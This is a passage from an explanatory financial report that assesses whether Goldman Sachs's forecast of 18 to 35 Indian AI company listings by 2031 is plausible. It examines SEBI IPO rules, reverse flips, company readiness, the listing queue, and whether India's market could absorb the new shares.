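- net tangible assets of at least ₹3 crore (about $310,000) in each of those years, normally with no more than half in cash and similar assets;
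- a net worth of at least ₹1 crore (about $100,000) in each of those years.

A company that fails any of these tests can still list through the institutional route. It has to use book-building and sell at least 75 per cent of the offer to qualified institutional buyers, such as mutual funds, insurers and foreign funds. If it can't sell that much to them, it must return all investors' money.

How much small investors can buy depends on the listing route. Small investors are those who apply for up to ₹200,000 (about $2,100) of shares, a limit that SEBI may revisit, according to Free Press Journal's *SEBI May Consider Revisiting ₹2 Lakh Investment Limit For Retail Investors*. The table gives the portions for a book-built IPO, based on the regulations on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, and a SEBI summary.

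| Buyers | Profit route | Institutional route |
|---|---|---|
| Small investors | At least 35% | At most 10% |
| Larger investors that are not institutions | At least 15% | At most 15% |
| Institutions | At most 50% | At least 75% |

Tamarind's IPO was worth $100 million. On the profit route, it would have reserved at least $35 million of shares for small investors. On the institutional route, it could have sold them no more than $10 million, though they could have bought freely at the market price once trading began. If institutions had wanted only $60 million of shares, the IPO would have failed on this route, no matter how many small investors applied.

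The profit threshold is tiny compared with the $2.9 billion at which Goldman's average company would list. A young company will find the three-year record harder to meet. Sarvam, for example, had almost no revenue before April 2025. Even if it makes its first operating profit in the year to March 2027, it can't complete three profitable years before March 2029, so it will need institutional investors if it wants to list sooner.

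Data centre and power companies should find the profit route easier. Operating profit is calculated before interest, so a company with large loans can pass the test even if interest payments leave it with a net loss.

To use the profit route, a company that changed its name in the past year must also have earned at least half of the previous full year's revenue from the activity its new name refers to. A cable maker couldn't simply add "AI" to its name and list on its profit record a few months later.

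SEBI is reviewing these rules. It last amended the wider regulations in March 2026, and in November it set up a ten-member panel to examine several fundraising routes, including IPOs, and make access easier, according to EconoTimes' *India's SEBI Forms Panel to Review Rules for Four Fundraising Routes*. Any resulting changes could help companies that list late in Goldman's forecast period.

SEBI proposed new rules for smaller companies in October, according to Prokerala's *SEBI proposes SME-only IPO route* (2026). Companies worth up to ₹1,000 crore (about $104 million) would have to list on the SME board, those worth more than ₹4,000 crore (about $415 million) would have to list on the mainboard, and those in between could choose. Goldman's average contender, worth about $0.7 billion today, would go to the mainboard. Some of the small model builders might have to start on the SME board, where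 their listings would count towards Goldman's number of companies but add little to its dollar total.

### Companies registered abroad

Many Indian startups have a parent company in Singapore or the United States, often because foreign investors preferred the laws and taxes there. InMobi, for example, built its business in Bengaluru under a Singapore parent. SEBI's ordinary IPO rules cover companies incorporated in India. A foreign company can sell Indian depository receipts, which represent its shares, but only the British bank Standard Chartered has done so.

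So in practice the company has to move its legal home to India first, a step known as a reverse flip. It can merge the foreign parent into the Indian subsidiary, or its investors can exchange their shares in the parent for shares in the Indian company. A merger needs approval from Indian authorities, but since September 2024 a foreign parent has been able to merge into its wholly owned Indian subsidiary through a faster procedure that avoids the company law tribunal.

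The move can be expensive, because tax authorities may treat an exchange of shares as a sale. Suppose Tamarind's parent is in Singapore and a fund holds 2 million shares that it bought at $12.50. The fund has no gain to tax if Tamarind moves while the shares are worth $12.50, but it has a gain of $55 million if Tamarind waits until they are worth $40. At a tax rate of 12.5 per cent, the fund would owe $6.9 million before it had received any cash. The best-known real case is PhonePe, a payments company that moved from Singapore in 2022. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, said its investors had paid almost ₹8,000 crore in tax, roughly $1 billion at the time.

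A company that expects its value to quadruple therefore has good reason to move early. If it waits, its investors may prefer a listing in New York.

### How many are ready?

The best available count of companies preparing to list comes from Redseer, which gave about 1,400 new-age companies a score out of 100. It based the scores on size, growth, profitability, price compared with similar listed companies, and the quality of management and accounts, using standards that varied by industry. Sixty companies scored 80 or more, which Redseer takes to mean they could list within 12 months. Another 150 scored between 60 and 79 and could list in 12 to 24 months.

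Those 210 companies are 15 per cent of Redseer's 1,400. The same share of Goldman's 70 would be 10 or 11 companies, well short of 18. But Redseer's 1,400 include many young businesses, while Goldman's 70 have all reached a middle or late stage. A closer comparison is an earlier Redseer result, reported by LatestLY in September 2025, which considered roughly a third of about 200 unicorns and near-unicorns ready for an IPO. A third of 70 is about 23, which is within Goldman's range.

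However, readiness is a poor guide to which companies list. Only 20 new-age companies went public in the year to March 2026. All 210 could list within two years only at five times that pace.

Companies also list without being ready, so a low score doesn't rule out an IPO. Of the 53 new-age companies already on the mainboard, only five scored 75 or more at their IPO, and 19 scored below 60. A low score is still a warning to buyers, because those 19 have lost an average of 6 per cent a year since listing. The five top scorers have gained an average of 46 per cent a year, though five companies are too few to prove much.

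Redseer has a commercial interest in counting many companies as nearly ready to list, because those companies are possible clients. It sells advice to companies preparing to list, and it was the named industry consultant on nine out of ten new-age IPOs in the two years to March 2026. In its report on the 1,400 companies, it invites executives to have their own company scored. Its figure of 210 nearly ready companies is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

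Redseer's figures on profits are easier to check. Fourteen of the 20 new-age companies that listed in the year to March 2026 were profitable, compared with four of eight in the year to March 2022. In one passage, Redseer seems to include companies "on a credible path" to profit in the earlier four, which would make the improvement larger. Investors have become more demanding, but they still buy loss-making companies. Six listed in the later year, compared with about four in the earlier one.

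Another rough estimate starts from the number of listings. If new-age companies keep going public at 20 a year, 100 will do so in five years. AI companies now receive about a fifth of private equity investment in India, and if they make up the same share of listings, 20 of the 100 will be AI companies. Power and data centre companies owned by older industrial groups would add to that, since they aren't usually counted as new-age. This method puts the total nearer to 18 than to 35, unless new-age listings speed up a lot.

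### Could AI companies list younger?

Prayank Swaroop, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel, thinks they could. In Business Standard's *Indian startups listing younger, AI firms could follow* (2026), he said companies built in the AI era were reaching $1 million in annual recurring revenue within a couple of months. Many startups used to take about three years to get there.

Indian companies in general are already listing sooner. According to Redseer's *India's IPO Reset*, the median age of new-age companies at listing fell from 15 years in the year to March 2022 to 11 in the year to March 2026. Swaroop's examples include Ola Electric, founded in 2017 and listed in 2024, and Zetwerk, which listed before it was ten years old. The trend isn't worldwide. Rachel Gerring, who leads IPO work in the Americas for the accounting firm EY, said in a 2026 report by the firm that companies were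 "staying private longer".

Goldman's forecast for its youngest companies depends on this trend. A contender founded after 2020 would have to list at age 11 or younger to do so by October 2031, when Sarvam would be eight.

But Swaroop added that public investors will ask whether such fast early growth can last. Annual recurring revenue is usually one month's subscription income multiplied by 12, so a startup can claim $1 million after taking in about $83,000 in a single month. Customers who signed up that quickly may soon leave.

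Even a company with a real $1 million in annual revenue would have to grow a hundredfold to reach $100 million, the level at which, according to Goldman's 2021 report, firms became more likely to consider listing. The table shows how long that would take.

| Annual revenue growth | Years from $1 million to $100 million |
|---|---|
| 200% (revenue triples) | 4.2 |
| 100% (revenue doubles) | 6.6 |
| 50% | 11.4 |

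Reaching the first million in two months instead of three years saves a company less than three years, while slowing from doubling every year to growing 50% a year adds almost five years. Swaroop's question about lasting growth therefore matters more for Goldman's forecast than how fast companies start.

Accel, which Free Press Journal lists among Zetwerk's investors, makes money when the companies it backs go public or are sold. That is a reason to discount Swaroop's optimism about younger listings. His warning about growth deserves more weight because it doesn't help him sell anything. He also said timing would depend on market conditions.

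### Who is in the queue?

The table lists AI-related companies that went public in 2026 or have taken steps towards an IPO. Some are borderline cases, and none is known to be on Goldman's list.

| Company | Business | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Amagi Media Labs | Television software | Listed in January 2026 at about $860 million |
| Fractal Analytics | AI and data analysis | Listed in February 2026 at $1.71 billion |
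| GenXAI Analytics | Business performance software | Listed on the SME board in June 2026 at ₹116 a share |
| ESDS Software Solution | Data centres | Listed on 4 September 2026 |
| Zetwerk | Electronics and other manufacturing | Listed in October 2026, after seeking a value of about $4 billion in March |
| Sify Infinit Spaces | Data centres | Filed in October 2025 to sell ₹3,700 crore of shares (about $420 million); planned its IPO for March 2026 at a value of up to $4.2 billion |
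| Tonbo Imaging | Thermal cameras and sights for armed forces | Gained SEBI approval in July 2026 |
| Transline Technologies | Surveillance and biometric identification | Gained SEBI approval in January 2026; still preparing in November |

Four of these companies listed in 2026, not counting Zetwerk, which is mainly a manufacturer. That is about the pace Goldman's lower assumption requires. But GenXAI is very small, and Amagi and Fractal listed at well under the forecast's $2.9 billion average. Goldman also counts only companies that were still private in October, so none of the four contributes to its total.

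Transline has gone months without using its approval to list. According to an October report by Moneycontrol Hindi, it received SEBI's observations in January 2026 and plans to sell only existing shares, 16.2 million of them, so the money will go to its current owners. It was still preparing to list on 1 November, when Moneycontrol Hindi reported that its revenue had risen from ₹114 crore to ₹371 crore in two years. With approval and growth of 80 per cent a year, it seems an obvious candidate to list, but under the usual 12-month limit it has only until January 2027 to do so.

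Many other companies are also waiting to list. In July the investment bank Equirus counted 175 companies with valid SEBI observations and another 70 waiting for them, as reported in *India IPO Market 2025* (2026). India's record is a little over 100 mainboard IPOs in a year, so the approved companies alone could take well over a year to list.

Sify Infinit is closest to the kind of company Goldman describes, because it is a large upstream company. Its parent, Sify Technologies, has traded on the American exchange Nasdaq since 1999, so an Indian listing would add a data centre business whose value is not already counted in India's market.

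The larger private AI companies have less pressing reasons to list. Sarvam and Neysa both attracted private money in 2026, which lets them put off an IPO. A high private valuation is a reason to wait, because the public market may value the company lower. The headline of VCCircle's *Reality check at IPOs as public market knocks down private market valuations* (2026) describes this risk, which Fractal's investors experienced.

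The table probably misses some companies. SEBI lets companies file their draft prospectus confidentially, so an AI company could be several months into the process before the public sees its accounts. But for 18 companies to list within two years, those preparing confidentially would have to far outnumber those publicly known.

### Companies that never reach the Indian market

Some of the 70 will drop out before they can list. A larger company may buy them, as Reliance did in 2019 when it took control of Haptik, a Mumbai chatbot company. If the buyer is listed in India, some of the value still reaches the Indian market through the buyer's share price, but none does if the buyer is American.

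Others may list abroad. Freshworks, a software company that began in Chennai, chose Nasdaq for its 2021 IPO, which valued it at about $10 billion. One company of that size would be worth a tenth of Goldman's upper figure. AI companies that sell mainly to American customers and have an American parent have the most reason to list in the US, because they would avoid the cost of moving the parent company to India and could find investors who know their competitors.

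A company can also stay private while its early investors sell their shares to other investors. These secondary sales brought in $38.7 billion across 305 deals between 2020 and August 2026, according to industry figures cited by Business Standard. That was 23.4 per cent of what private equity and venture capital funds in India received from selling their investments. In 2025 the number of deals rose from 53 to 58, but their total value fell by 40 per cent to about $4 billion, so the average deal shrank from $126 million to $69 million.

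Secondary sales make an IPO less urgent, but they are more likely to delay a listing than to prevent it. Fractal's shareholders made a large secondary sale only seven months before the company listed. A delay would still matter for Goldman's forecast if it pushed listings past 2031.

Some companies will also fail, even though Goldman's contenders have passed the earliest and riskiest stage. Builder.ai, a London company with a large workforce in India, had passed that stage too. It promised to make building an app almost as easy as ordering a pizza, and investors valued it at more than $1 billion, but it became insolvent in 2025.

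If a quarter of the 70 companies fail, are acquired or list abroad by 2031, about 53 would remain. Two-thirds of those would have to list in India to reach Goldman's upper figure of 35. Reaching the lower figure would require only a third, about the same share of large new-age companies that Redseer considered ready in 2025.

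## Could India's market absorb the new shares?

India's market could probably absorb the AI listings in Goldman's forecast. Companies together worth $50 billion to $100 billion would have to sell perhaps $5 billion to $25 billion of shares in their IPOs, spread over several years, and Indian IPOs raised $18.5 billion in 2025 alone. Timing is a bigger problem than size, because demand for new shares can disappear for months, and since October investors have become keener on India but warier of AI.

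### One or two per cent of the market

Companies listed on BSE were worth ₹508.98 lakh crore, or $5.48 trillion, on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Investors become richer by ₹34.61 trillion as Sensex surges in November* (2026). Goldman's forecast of $50 billion to $100 billion is 0.9 to 1.8 per cent of that.

Redseer's figures give a similar result. Business Standard reported that the consultancy values India's 53 listed new-age companies at about $150 billion, roughly 3 per cent of the mainboard, which implies a mainboard worth about $5 trillion. The 3 per cent figure is more likely to be right than the 4.6 per cent given in Kotak Neo's *India's New-Age Listed Companies To Hit $1 Trillion Market Cap By 2030* (2026), because a 4.6 per cent share would make the whole market worth only $3.3 trillion, less than in 2021.

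Ordinary price movements can change the market's value by as much as the forecast AI listings could add. The value of BSE-listed companies rose by about $370 billion in the first 23 days of November. On 30 November alone, companies listed on the National Stock Exchange (NSE) gained ₹7.8 lakh crore, or about $84 billion, according to Business Standard's *Markets roar back in November; Nifty reclaims 26K after 11 months* (2026).

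A single listing can also add more than Goldman expects from all the AI companies. Jio Platforms was worth $137 billion on its first day of trading, according to The National's *Reliance’s Jio soars on market debut after Indian record $3.1bn IPO* (2026), although Reliance's share price already reflected much of that. Such listings raise the market's total value without raising its indices. The total value of BSE-listed companies passed ₹500 lakh crore for the first time in early November, partly because of new listings, according to Yadav's *BSE Market Wealth Crosses Historic ₹500 Lakh Crore Milestone* (2026). At the end of the month, the Sensex, BSE's index of 30 large companies, was still below its 2025 peak.

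The forecast is much larger relative to the new-age companies, because the AI listings would increase their combined value by a third to two-thirds if all the AI companies counted as new-age. The average listed new-age company is worth $2.8 billion, and the average company in Goldman's forecast would be worth $2.9 billion at listing, so Indian investors would be used to companies of that size.

### Redseer's $1 trillion projection

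Redseer expects listed new-age companies to be worth about $1 trillion by 2030, nearly seven times their current value. The AI listings Goldman forecasts would account for only 6 to 12 per cent of that increase.

The projection assumes that the mainboard roughly doubles in value over five years and that new-age companies reach 11.5 per cent of it, or about $1 trillion. If the 53 companies already listed only kept pace with the market, they would be worth about $300 billion in 2030, and new listings would have to provide the other $700 billion. Even if all 210 companies that Redseer considers ready or nearly ready went public, they would have to average $3.3 billion each in value and list at more than twice the recent pace of 20 a year.

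Redseer's earlier article *India's new-age IPO gold rush* based the same $1 trillion figure on a growing supply of IPO-ready companies, sound regulation and continued domestic investment. India then had about 30 listed new-age companies, together worth less than $110 billion. Their number has since grown by about three-quarters, but their combined value by only about 40 per cent. Redseer's *Indian tech's trillion dollar trajectory*, which describes a joint report with HSBC, gave 2033 as the date for reaching $1 trillion.

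Redseer's projection only weakly supports Goldman's forecast because it assumes that a great many companies will list and that investors will keep buying.

### How much would buyers have to pay?

Buyers pay only for the shares on offer. In the invented Tamarind example, those shares cost $100 million, while the company's market capitalisation is $400 million.

SEBI sets a minimum for how much of itself a company must sell. In September 2025 its board approved lower minimums for very large companies:

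| Company's value at listing | Minimum sold in the IPO |
|---|---|
| Up to ₹1,600 crore ($165 million) | 25% |
| ₹1,600 crore to ₹4,000 crore ($415 million) | ₹400 crore ($41 million) of shares |
| ₹4,000 crore to ₹50,000 crore ($5.2 billion) | 10% |
| ₹50,000 crore to ₹1 lakh crore ($10.4 billion) | 8% |
| ₹1 lakh crore to ₹5 lakh crore ($52 billion) | 2.75%, and at least ₹6,250 crore ($650 million) |
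| More than ₹5 lakh crore | 2.5%, and at least ₹15,000 crore ($1.6 billion) |

Jio used the new scale to sell about 3 per cent of the company, whereas the old rules required at least 5 per cent. The sale raised $3.17 billion, according to FinanceAsia's *India's Jio Platforms lists at 21% premium* (2026).

Goldman's average company, worth $2.9 billion at listing, would have to sell at least 10 per cent, or $290 million of shares. Many companies sell more than the minimum. Fractal sold about 18 per cent of itself in February. A range of 10 to 25 per cent therefore seems reasonable for the whole group:

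| Value of companies that list | Share sold | Total raised | Per year over five years | Per year over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 10% | $5 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $50 billion | 25% | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| $100 billion | 10% | $10 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| $100 billion | 25% | $25 billion | $5 billion | $12.5 billion |

Indian IPOs raised a record $18.5 billion in 2025, according to Redseer. (Domain-b reported $22 billion, which may come from a broader count.) Spread over five years, the AI listings would need 5 to 27 per cent of Redseer's total each year. Over two years, they could need up to 68 per cent a year, which would leave little for other companies, but so many AI companies are unlikely to be ready that soon.

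The IPO market may also grow. Redseer estimates that Indian IPOs could raise about $40 billion in 2030, including $15 billion from new-age companies, according to Business Today's *New age firms could account for 40% of India’s IPO proceeds* (2026). Even $5 billion of AI shares would then be an eighth of the year's total.

### When early investors can sell

Indian rules stop many shareholders from selling during a fixed lock-in period after a listing. When it ends, their shares can add to the supply, on top of those sold in the IPO.

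Anchor investors, the institutions that agree to buy shares just before an IPO opens to the public, can sell half their shares after 30 days and the rest after 90. Most investors who owned shares before the IPO must wait six months to sell. Founders and parent companies must keep a fifth of the company for at least 18 months.

The fund that backed Tamarind still had 1.5 million shares after the IPO, worth $60 million at the IPO price. If it sells them all six months later, other investors will have to put in another sum equal to more than half of what they paid in the IPO.

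The same thing could happen across Goldman's whole group. If early investors sold another 20 per cent of each company within the forecast period, buyers would need $15 billion to $45 billion in total, instead of $5 billion to $25 billion. Over five years, the higher total would come to $3 billion to $9 billion a year. The 20 per cent is hypothetical, but venture capital funds have to sell eventually to repay their own investors.

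Some companies would also have to sell more shares to meet SEBI's rules. A company worth up to ₹50,000 crore that lists with less than 25 per cent of its shares held by the public normally has three years to reach that level. Shares held by venture capital funds usually count as public, so a typical startup would already comply. A data centre company that belongs to an industrial group might not, because the shares its parent holds don't count.

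Indian investors are already having to absorb a large supply of newly tradable shares. Lock-ins on shares worth about $35 billion end between November 2026 and January 2027, according to a November report by Moneycontrol Hindi, which notes that the owners won't sell them all. The figure for July to September was $11 billion across 53 companies, according to an analysis by the brokerage Nuvama reported by Sethuraman (2026) in *Over $11 Billion in Pre-listing Lock-ins to Expire by September*. Indian shares rose strongly in November while some of these lock-ins were ending, which is encouraging, but foreign investors were also buying at a record rate that month.

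Business Standard's *23 companies to see IPO lock-in expiry by Nov-end* (2026) said that about 13 per cent of Jio's total shares would become free to trade when a 30-day lock-in ended. That can't be right, since Jio's IPO sold only about 3 per cent of the company. The figure is probably 13 per cent of the shares offered in the IPO, worth about $400 million at the IPO price.

### The queue

AI companies will have to compete with other companies that want to go public. In September, companies planning mainboard IPOs hoped to raise ₹3.86 lakh crore (about $40 billion), 3.5 times the ₹1.10 lakh crore raised so far that year, according to Business Today's *India’s mainboard IPO pipeline hits Rs 3.86 lakh crore* (2026). The figures come from AIBI, an association of Indian investment bankers, whose members benefit from having more companies planning IPOs.

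At 2025's record pace, the market would need more than two years to clear that queue. Only part of the queue competes with AI companies, because it probably includes some AI companies and some of the others will give up or let their approvals lapse. But an AI company that files in 2027 may find that investors have plenty of profitable alternatives.

By 11 October, 96 IPOs had raised more than ₹1.1 lakh crore in 2026, and 35 of them took place in September, according to Free Press Journal's *IPO Boom Continues, Jio Platforms And 11 Others Set To Hit Market* (2026). Jio and Zetwerk brought the total to about $15 billion later that month. Redseer projects $21 billion to $24 billion for the whole year, so other companies would have to raise at least $6 billion more by the end of December to reach that range.

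Redseer expects $19 billion to $22 billion of its total to come from the second half of the year. That leaves only about $2 billion for the first half, when war had made oil expensive and Indian shares were weak. In a half-year like that, even $1 billion of AI shares would take up half of all the money going into IPOs. A five-year average doesn't show this problem. Companies that miss a good period may have to wait a year for the next one, and only a few such delays would fit within Goldman's forecast period.

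### Jio and NSE

Two very large IPOs tested the market. Shares in NSE, the country's largest stock exchange, began trading on 24 September, and Jio's followed on 28 October.

| | NSE | Jio Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| IPO price | ₹1,785 | ₹1,119 |
| Shares requested, compared with shares on offer | 5.7 times | 22.3 times |
| First-day close, compared with IPO price | 1.8% higher | 27% higher |
| Price in mid-November, compared with IPO price | 16% higher | 25% higher |

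NSE's shares fell below the IPO price within days, as IBTimes India's *NSE shares dip below IPO price, decline over 6% from peak value* (2026) reported, and reached ₹1,640, 8 per cent below it, on 23 October. That was also the last scheduled day of bidding for Jio, so some investors may have sold NSE shares to pay for Jio's. But foreign funds were also selling Indian shares that month, so the date alone is weak evidence. By 16 November NSE was worth ₹5.11 lakh crore (about $55 billion), according to Business Standard's *NSE stock market-cap crosses ₹5 trillion; scrip up 16% from IPO price* (2026).

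Most of the demand for Jio came from institutions, which asked for 70.55 times the shares set aside for them, while small investors asked for 2.72 times their portion (Mirza, 2026, *Jio Platforms shares debut at 21% premium to IPO price*). Such figures exaggerate real demand, because an institution that expects to get only a fraction of its order has a reason to ask for more than it wants. Still, strong institutional demand is good news for AI companies without a record of profits, which have to sell most of their shares to institutions.

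Smaller IPOs did well too. Business Standard looked at 11 companies whose first lock-in was due to end in late November, including Jio, and all were trading above their IPO prices. Tonbo Imaging, the thermal camera maker that gained SEBI approval in July, was trading furthest above its IPO price, by about 120 per cent. Among 12 companies that had listed earlier, eight were above their IPO prices and four were below.

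These results make more listings likely, since owners want to sell when recent buyers have made money. But Jio is a famous company with hundreds of millions of customers and large profits, so its success is weak evidence of demand for a young AI company. Fractal's IPO in February attracted bids for only 2.81 times the shares on offer.

### Who would buy?

Indian households are the steadiest source of money. Many pay a fixed sum into mutual funds every month through systematic investment plans. These plans took in about ₹29,500 crore ($3.3 billion) in October 2025, according to the Association of Mutual Funds in India, nearly as much as Jio raised in its IPO. At that rate, they collect about $40 billion a year, eight times what the AI listings would need in the most demanding five-year case.

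Only some of this money is available for new AI shares. Households also withdraw money from funds, and the funds buy bonds and shares of companies already listed. In the past two years, domestic investors have had to buy most of what foreigners sold.

Domestic investors absorbed the NSE and Jio listings in September and October, even though foreign investors withdrew ₹35,861 crore (about $3.7 billion) and ₹34,843 crore in those months. This supports the claim in Redseer's *India's biggest IPO year is about to be beaten in six months* that domestic investors can absorb the planned listings without waiting for foreign money to return. Neha Agarwal, who heads share sales at the investment bank JM Financial, also told Free Press Journal that domestic money was supporting IPOs. But she said investors had become more selective about prices, profits and corporate governance, which could make it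 harder for companies to list at four times their present value.

Foreign money is less reliable but can arrive in very large amounts. Foreign investors put a net ₹1.27 lakh crore (about $13.7 billion) into Indian shares in the first 23 days of November, the most in any month on record. *Capital Markets and Market Infrastructure Institutions in India* (2026), an industry report hosted by NSE, puts their net investment in Indian shares, bonds and funds over six financial years at $41.8 billion, about three times the November figure.

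### What has changed since October?

Indian shares have recovered sharply since Goldman published its forecast. The Nifty 50 gained 13.44 per cent in November, its best month since April 2020, and ended the month less than 1 per cent below its record close. Business Standard credited foreign buying, a stronger rupee and a $20-a-barrel fall in the oil price. Higher share prices let a company raise the same sum by selling a smaller stake, so the rally should encourage owners to list.

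AI shares fell over the same period, which complicates the outlook for the companies in the forecast. Anthropic's IPO showed that investors will put a lot of money into AI but have become nervous about it. Investors asked for nearly seven times the shares available, according to Business Standard, and paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. IANS's *Anthropic slides nearly 10 pc after blockbuster IPO debut* (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day 17 per cent higher, then fell more than 9 per cent the next day as AI shares dropped generally. That left them about 6 per cent above the IPO price.

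Anthropic and its co-founders raised $119.5 billion, including the extra shares sold by the underwriters. This is almost five times the maximum the Indian AI companies would need under the 25 per cent assumption. Global investors have enough money for them, though the companies may have to compete for it with OpenAI, which could list in 2027. Competition from American listings should matter less to Indian households and mutual funds, which invest mainly at home.

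The listing also gives investors a price to compare other companies with. Anthropic traded at roughly 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. At 40 times its 2026 revenue, Sarvam would be worth about $190 million instead of $1.5 billion. Investors might accept a higher multiple because Sarvam is growing from a small base, but the comparison gives its owners another reason to wait.

The fall in AI shares even helped cause India's rally. A PTI report carried by Business Standard listed it among the reasons for November's gains, along with oil, earnings and foreign buying. In December, Goldman's Sunil Koul told IANS that foreign investors were returning mainly because they were moving money out of technology and AI and into India. He thought there was "more to go", because about $45 billion of the money they had withdrawn had not yet returned.

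That $45 billion would be more than enough to buy every share in the AI IPOs, but investors who buy Indian shares to reduce their exposure to AI are unlikely to spend much of it on them. They might make an exception for power companies. Koul told IANS that Goldman recommends giving industrial companies and utilities more weight in a portfolio than they have in the index. An upstream company with profits and a full order book could therefore list in 2027 even if AI shares stay weak, while a model builder would probably have to wait for those shares to recover.
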